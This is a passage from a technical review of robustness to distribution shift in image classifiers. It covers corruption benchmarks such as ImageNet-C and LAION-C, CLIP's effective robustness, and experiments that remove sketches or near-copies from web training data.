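In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues studied when classifiers depart from the usual relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under a shift. They looked for model properties that predict accuracy under a shift better than ordinary accuracy does.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues based one of their measures on the fact that any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Each pattern has a strength, called its amplitude, and a position, called its phase. The phases preserve most of the outlines, so a person can usually still recognise a picture after its amplitudes have changed. The researchers replaced the amplitudes of one picture with those of another in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the classifier first changed its answer. A classifier that changes its answer later has a higher tolerance.

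The table covers 28 ordinary ImageNet models and five from an ImageNet-C leaderboard. It shows how much of the variation in shifted accuracy each property explains.

| Shifted test set | Explained by ordinary accuracy | Explained by tolerance to changed amplitudes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Sketches | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 0.60 | 0.85 |
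| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C, defocus blur | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.18 | 0.15 |

On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, ordinary accuracy explains nearly all the differences between these models, which leaves almost nothing for robustness to corruptions to explain. On renditions and sketches, as on contrast changes and noise, ordinary accuracy leaves a lot unexplained, and a model's tolerance to changed amplitudes explains more. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that corruptions and renditions have something in common. The evidence is limited, because the five leaderboard models may account for most of the departures from the line, and a correlation cannot show that tolerance causes robustness.

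Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on clean images, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise. In all three cases, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 well, explaining 86% to 93% of the variation. On images with Gaussian noise, it explained 94% of the variation in accuracy for networks trained on such noise, but only 23% for those trained on clean images and 11% for those trained with AugMix. The researchers suggest that prediction works better when the training and test images have a similar mix of coarse and fine patterns.

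Models built on CLIP departed furthest from the line on ImageNet's shifted test sets, probably in part because they were trained on web images. Among those models, measures based on wave patterns often explained 90% or more of the variation, but no single measure was best for every shift and every group of models.

### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

The choice of corruptions may also affect how well a test predicts natural robustness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, point out that a test with many kinds of noise gives too much weight to noise. They wanted a selection that covers different kinds of change evenly.

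They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps. Let $R_c^m$ be model $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean images. Model $m_1$ trained on corruption $c_1$, model $m_2$ on corruption $c_2$, and model $0$ only on clean images. The overlap is

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{0}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{0}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{0}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

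Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose training on shot noise raises a network's ratio under shot noise from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on Gaussian noise raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. The fraction is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. If the fraction is also 0.75 when the two noises are swapped, their overlap is 0.75.

A program sorted the corruptions into six categories by their overlaps. Five categories roughly cover spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. Across 21 ImageNet models, losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories.

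Laugros and colleagues then drew thousands of random selections of corruptions and checked how well the average loss under each selection predicted the loss on five natural sets. With six corruptions, the mean correlation was 0.668 if they came from two categories and 0.716 if they came from all six categories. It rose to 0.748 with three corruptions from each category, and was lower when the number per category was unequal. The table compares the balanced selections of 18 corruptions with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, an older test that uses sequences of slightly altered pictures.

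| Natural test set | Balanced selections | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Sketches | 0.73 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.86 to 0.92 |

The balanced selections did clearly better on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, but worse on ImageNetV2, which Laugros and colleagues leave unexplained.

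The correlations of 0.79 and above on ImageNetV2 measure something different from Taori and colleagues' 0.24, so the results need not conflict. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which depends on how accurate a model is to begin with. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, for example, ResNet-18 has 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet and loses 34.8 points under corruptions, while EfficientNet-B5 has 83.1% and loses 22.8. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts that models with these accuracies will lose about 12.5 and 11.1 points on ImageNetV2. The more accurate model loses less in both tests, although neither model has a robustness intervention. Differences in ordinary accuracy can therefore produce a high correlation by themselves.

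Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons require models of similar accuracy, and write that theirs qualify. But their models range from a ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images, whose accuracy Taori and colleagues list as 84.2%. Balancing the categories may still be a good idea, since it improved the correlation with the same 21 models each time. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with effective robustness to find out whether balancing helps predict robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

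### Simulated and real bad weather

Photographs taken in bad weather are the natural test sets that most closely resemble synthetic corruptions. For semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* also gives correlations for individual weather conditions. The study took models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary street scenes, and tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

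| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the two look different to people. Simulated fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and simulated frost predicted it better. The brightness corruption also predicted performance at night poorly, which is less surprising because it makes images lighter.

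The study's conclusion that researchers don't need to photograph real conditions is too strong given its own result for fog. The correlations also don't control for ordinary accuracy, so part of the 0.76 may only reflect that better segmentation models do better in any weather. Fog may also affect these models more than classifiers, because it can hide the edges of objects while leaving the main object recognizable.

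### Recent tests on classifiers

Training on images from an image generator can also help with real ones. Dünkel and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on equal parts of ImageNet photographs and images they generated with snow, cartoon styles and other shifts. Its accuracy improved on a real shifted dataset without falling much on ImageNet. As with DeepAugment, this shows that a particular kind of synthetic training can help on real images, but it doesn't show that a score on synthetic images predicts accuracy on all real images.

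*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared vision transformers trained in different ways, including some that learned to copy another network's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of an image. The training methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural test sets. The three copying networks scored between 70.7% and 71.2% on ImageNet-C, below a network trained from scratch (72.2%) and a fine-tuned one (75.5%). The last two figures come from one training run each, so the order could change with more runs. One of the copying networks had also gained 6.1 points on ImageNet-C just by completing its training, more than the gap between any two methods.

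## What counts as out-of-distribution for models trained on the web

A test set is **out-of-distribution** for a model if its images come from a different distribution than the model's training images. Whether the term applies therefore depends on the training set, but papers often leave that out and call ImageNet-R, for example, "an out-of-distribution dataset". This did little harm when nearly every model trained on ImageNet-1k. It is misleading for models trained on web-scale data, meaning hundreds of millions or more captioned images gathered from web pages with little manual selection. Such data includes drawings, blurry photos and many other kinds of images that testers once collected because ImageNet had few of them.

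Under a strict reading of the definition, nearly every test set is out-of-distribution for a web-trained model. A test set of only sketches has a different mix of images than the web does, even if the web contains millions of sketches. For a classifier, it matters more whether the training data includes a fair number of images like those in the test set. By this standard, the same test set can be out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on the web.

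### Sketches and blur in two training sets

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many drawings each kind of training data contains. The researchers labelled by hand 19,000 images from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. They labelled an image as natural if it had fine textures, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in sketches, paintings and graphics. Mixed cases formed a third group. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used the classifiers to sort all of LAION-200M.

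At least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions by a cautious count, and 13.9% by a more balanced estimate. For ImageNet's training images, the figures are 0.4% and 1.2%. LAION-200M therefore contains at least 16 million renditions, while ImageNet may have as few as 5,000.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared individual images. They measured the similarity $s$ of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, which reflects both content and style. For each test image $t_i$, they then found the most similar image in a training set $D$:

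$$s_i(D)=\max_{x\in D}\,s(t_i,x)$$

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were closer to LAION-400M, while ImageNet's validation images were closer to ImageNet's training images. The share of test images with a near-copy in the training data shows the same pattern:

| Test set | Near-copy in LAION-400M | Near-copy in ImageNet's training images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet validation set | 0.14% | 2.67% |

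There was no significant difference between the two training sets on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Training on web data thus gives a model more exposure to drawings, but not to the kinds of images in every test set on which ImageNet models do poorly.

Li and colleagues, who made LAION-C, searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions, including blur. They did not count the images, so we don't know how many blurred ones a model trained on LAION has seen.

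### CLIP on the shifted test sets

CLIP made the effect of web data on robustness a prominent question. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images and their captions, so that each image's embedding would be closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. They then tested it on ImageNet by zero-shot classification.

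The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-101, but it lost much less accuracy on images from new sources. CLIP models narrowed the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%.

The table also gives results for a final classifier that the researchers trained on ImageNet's labels, using CLIP's embeddings as input. EfficientNet-L2 was among the best earlier models.

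| Test set | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP with a classifier trained on ImageNet | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| YouTube video, main frames | 95.2% | 68.7% | 67.7% |

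Training CLIP on ImageNet's labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy under natural shifts fell slightly. Only ImageNetV2 accuracy clearly improved, and by less than usual. A model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet should score 64.4% on ImageNetV2, according to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted. Zero-shot CLIP, which had that ImageNet accuracy, scored 5.7 points above the prediction, a margin called effective robustness. After the training, the margin was 1.3 points. Effective robustness also fell gradually as the researchers gave the classifier more labelled ImageNet images per class.

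Most of CLIP's lead on the YouTube frames comes from class names. ImageNet has no "person" class, so testers accept "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver" as correct for a person, while CLIP can use the word "person". When CLIP had to use ImageNet's classes, its accuracy on the video sets was about the same as after training on ImageNet. Using each dataset's own class names added 5 points to average effective robustness, nearly all of it on a few datasets.

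Radford and colleagues also checked whether CLIP's training data contained copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and they estimated that overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any dataset. ObjectNet cannot overlap, since its pictures are newer than CLIP's training data. But a search for copies does not detect other images in the same style. The team thought CLIP's large lead on ImageNet-R probably came from the amount of creative content in its training data.

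CLIP's developers found almost no images in its training data similar to those in MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a very simple program that works directly on the pixels. The developers concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of poor generalisation, and instead relies on training data so varied that most test images resemble something in it.

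*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, but generally did no better on the benchmark's other tests.

### Data, language, size and training objective

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, any of which could explain its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and the contrastive training objective.

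ImageNet-Captions contains 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original Flickr texts. To test the effect of captions, one network was trained on the images and texts, as CLIP is, and an ordinary classifier was trained on the same images with class labels. The classifier was more accurate, so the fairest comparison is between the network trained with texts and a classifier trained on only 30% of the images.

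| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

The network trained on captions was no more robust, except perhaps on ObjectNet. Half a million captions might have been too few for it to learn language well, so the team repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to as much as 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

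In another experiment, researchers kept the varied images and removed most of the language. YFCC-15M is a set of 15 million Flickr images with English text, and CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. The researchers trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that learns to match altered versions of the same picture. They then taught it ImageNet's classes from 1.7 million YFCC images whose text mentioned exactly one class name, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under natural shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness.

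The other causes seemed to contribute little. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive objectives had almost no effective robustness. More than a hundred variations of the text prompts changed effective robustness only about as much as mixing in random answers, which lowers accuracy on both test sets. To assess the effect of training set size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which networks trained on part of a dataset stayed on the same line as those trained on all of it.

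Researchers have concluded that the kinds of images in the training data account for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled. However, the experiments used models much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP and didn't identify which images improve robustness.

### Predicting accuracy from two reference test sets

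Shi, Carlini and colleagues point out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) that measuring effective robustness from ImageNet accuracy alone favours models that did not train on ImageNet. A classifier trained on ImageNet has an advantage on ImageNet's own test images, and because it scores high there, testers expect it to be more accurate on other images.

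Which models have higher effective robustness can depend on the reference test set. With ImageNet as the reference, CLIP models trained on YFCC had higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet classifiers did. When the reference was a test set made from YFCC, the ImageNet classifiers generally had higher effective robustness, even though the models and their predictions were the same.

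Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two reference test sets, one for each kind of training data. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on these sets, the expected accuracy is

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

On the logit scale, the baseline is now a plane instead of a line. Fitting the plane to the scores of many models gives the weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the offset $b$.

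Suppose, for example, that both weights are 0.5 and the offset is −0.5. An ImageNet classifier scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on web images, while a web-trained model scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on web images. The formula predicts 48% on the shifted set for both. If both score 48%, neither has any effective robustness. A tester who used only ImageNet accuracy as the baseline would see one model fall from 70% to 48% and the other from 50% to 48%, and would wrongly conclude that the web-trained model was far more robust.

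To apply this to LAION, the team used 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images, and 56 trained on mixtures of the two datasets. They made the second reference set from LAION images kept out of training and labelled them by matching captions to class names. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points. The team used all 107 models to set the baseline, so the difference between the two groups matters more than either figure alone.

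| Shifted test set | ImageNet models, one reference | LAION models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references | LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −1.2 | +1.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.5 | +9.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.6 | +8.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | −1.9 | +4.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | −5.1 | +6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The LAION models are ahead by 11 points on average with one reference set, but the difference disappears with two. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explains 22% of the variation between models, while the two accuracies together explain 98%. Adding the second set reduced average effective robustness from 2.6 to 0.8 points for the models trained on YFCC. For larger CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, it reduced the average from 22.6 to 1.3 points, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

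The same method removes most of an advantage that ImageNet networks seem to have on CIFAR images. Their average effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 was 3.9 points with CIFAR-10 as the only reference, but fell to 0.6 points when ImageNet was added as a second reference.

CLIP models are still much better at recognising sketches, and they are the models to prefer for classifying them. These results mean that accuracy on ordinary web images already predicts this advantage. That is less surprising for LAION than it may seem, because a test set drawn from LAION probably contains drawings too. Adding it as a reference therefore partly adjusts for how well a model handles drawings.

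The method also requires knowing what data a model was trained on. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so nobody can make a matching reference set for the original model. Shi and colleagues add that test sets like ImageNet-Sketch may no longer be out-of-distribution for models trained on large web collections.

### Removing near-copies and removing whole styles

The two studies led by Mayilvahanan tested the role of familiar images directly, by removing them from the training data and training CLIP again.

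The 2023 study removed training images that closely resembled the test images. The team began with LAION-200M and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar. The remaining collection was no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
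|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 59.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 59.5% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 59.6% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 58.6% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Removing training images very similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that set by 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP's advantage fell from 36 points to about 30. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that very similar training images contribute to CLIP's accuracy but are not its main cause.

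Their method left many sketches in the training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the method removed similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of cats and chairs could remain. The team acknowledged this and said they did not claim to measure performance on an entirely unfamiliar style. They saw no clear way to decide which images belong to a style, for example whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

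The 2024 study tried to solve this problem with its classifiers for natural images and renditions. To keep the collections pure, the team accepted only images that a classifier could place with an estimated precision of 98%. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The team trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images of different kinds. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets, since some images in ImageNet-R, for example, look like photographs.

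| Training data (57 million images) | Photographic test sets | Rendition test sets | Cleaned photographic sets | Cleaned rendition sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random images from LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions reduced accuracy on renditions by almost half, and by more than half on the cleaned test sets, but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The proportional loss on renditions was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so the team expects it to hold for larger ones. The true effect may be larger, because at 98% precision LAION-Natural could still contain about a million images of the wrong kind.

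The measurements in the two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without having trained on a nearly identical one, but it does much worse if it has trained on hardly any drawings. At least 6.4% of the images left after the largest removal in the 2023 study were renditions, which explains how accuracy could stay so high. The earlier study left open the possibility that a model might use what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog.

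The studies conflict in interpretation. The first suggests that CLIP uses the scale and variety of its data to learn features that generalise better. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that much of CLIP's generalisation to renditions comes from training on images in the same style. Their results support that, but they also found that photographs help somewhat, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

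On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION images. Training on drawings therefore does not explain CLIP's results on new photographs. The variety of photographs on the web might explain them, as might the choice of ImageNet as the only reference, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

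### LAION-C

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach with LAION-C. They left the training data alone and designed corruptions so artificial that few web images should resemble them. There are six, each at five levels of severity:

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with another image of similar average colour | 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles |
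| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 shifted regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes | 224 to 60 columns of strokes |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other images over the picture | 100 to 1,200 patches |
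| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness units |

To make the task manageable for people, the team merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair and fruit. They chose 273 validation images for each and removed any that showed objects from two of the broad classes. Across all distortions and severities, the test has about 131,000 images.

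The study tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person sat in a dark room, saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The participants completed 11,400 trials in total and earned a bonus for high accuracy. Practice rounds used different distortions from the test so that participants could not get used to the test distortions beforehand.

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
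|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
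| All six | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

The best models match the best people on vertical lines and glitched pictures, do slightly worse on mosaics, and do much better on the other three. Li and colleagues call this a "paradigm shift" because people did much better than models in similar tests a few years earlier. Multimodal models newer than GPT-4o may score higher.

The "best person" column gives the highest human score in each part of the test, so its scores don't all come from one person. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people took each part, and a larger group would probably have included someone better. People also had little time, while the models had no time limit.

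The models don't seem to solve the task in the way people do. Li and colleagues compared their errors using a measure called error consistency. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which a model and people are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Agreement between models and people on which images they get wrong stayed below about 0.45, on a scale where 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images and 0 means no more agreement than chance. At the highest severity, stickers hide 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. If a model identifies a hidden boat from the water around it, its correct answer is weak evidence that it can recognise unfamiliar images of boats.

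### Does difficulty show that images are unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. The first is that they easily found images in LAION that look like ImageNet-C's. They do not report a similar search for images that look like LAION-C's. Photo mosaics and glitch art are popular genres, so LAION probably contains some of each, though perhaps not many.

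They also compared the collections using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network describes every image by a list of numbers, and the FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of these lists in two collections:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C differs more from LAION as a whole. But a set of only pencil sketches could also be far from LAION's average, even though LAION contains millions of drawings. The FID therefore cannot show whether a training set includes images of a given kind.

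The remaining evidence is that models trained on large web collections score much lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Li and colleagues reason that if models solve a test almost perfectly, either they generalise very well or the test is not really out-of-distribution. If the same models score much lower on another test, that test is probably further from their training data.

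This inference is weakened by the fact that images can be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity. A photograph with a black square over the object is impossible to classify, however many such photographs a model has trained on. Li and colleagues also raised the severity of each distortion until either people or a standard vision transformer did no better than guessing, which partly explains the low scores. Images can also be unfamiliar to a model without being hard in general. For example, CLIP misread handwritten digits that a very simple program read correctly.

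Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They started with a large vision transformer that scored 99.8% on clean images of the 16 classes. To check that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them, they trained it on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. If this training restores accuracy on distorted images, unfamiliarity was part of the problem.

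| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 65% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 87% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 90% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 83% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 72% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 57% |

Training on these distortions removed about 70% of the total loss, which supports the claim that they were unfamiliar to the model. For stickers, over 40% of the loss remained, probably because the patches destroy much of the information. Stickers are the hardest of the six distortions, but their difficulty is the least reliable sign of unfamiliarity. Running the same experiment on ImageNet-C would show whether training helps less there, as it should if web-trained models are already familiar with those corruptions.

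LAION-C and ImageNet-C also rank models somewhat differently. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that they rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

Li and colleagues recommend LAION-C partly because it separates models more clearly. For nine models pre-trained on LAION, they report a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other shifted test sets. But the published averages of four LAION-trained models range from 36% to 57%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the 27-point figure probably includes differences between severity levels as well as between models.

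### Recent scores on the standard test sets

Researchers still evaluate new models on the older test sets. *U-JEPA* (2026), which presents a model for images and text, includes ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch among its tests. It restricts answers to 200 classes on ImageNet-R but allows all 1,000 on ImageNet-Sketch, so its scores on these two sets are not directly comparable.

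The ordinary ImageNet test hardly separates the leading models any more. The best model in *Xray-Visual Models* is only 0.1 points more accurate than PE-G, the large version of the Perception Encoder vision model. Sampling error alone is about 0.3 points either way with 50,000 test images.

ImageNetV2 is unlikely to separate them either. It has only 10,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 0.8 points, and accuracy on it closely follows accuracy on ImageNet. *DINOv3* uses it to check for overfitting to the ImageNet validation set rather than to test models on unusual images.

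The other sets showed large differences between DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2, both of which learn from images without labels:

| Test set | DINOv3 compared with DINOv2 | DINOv3 compared with other leading models |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | +13 points | Slightly behind Perception Encoder, ahead of SigLIP 2 |
| ImageNet-R | +10 points | About equal |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +6 points | About equal |
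| ImageNet-C | not stated | Best |

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch can therefore still reveal a weaker model, but they no longer clearly separate the leading ones. ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A do. On ImageNet-A, DINOv3 is also slightly behind Perception Encoder and ahead of SigLIP 2. Small leads on these sets are hard to interpret because several per cent of the labels in some of them may be wrong. The scores also don't show why one model does better than another. DINOv3's ten-point gain on renditions could come from a better training method or from more drawings in its training data, and finding out would require retraining it without the drawings.
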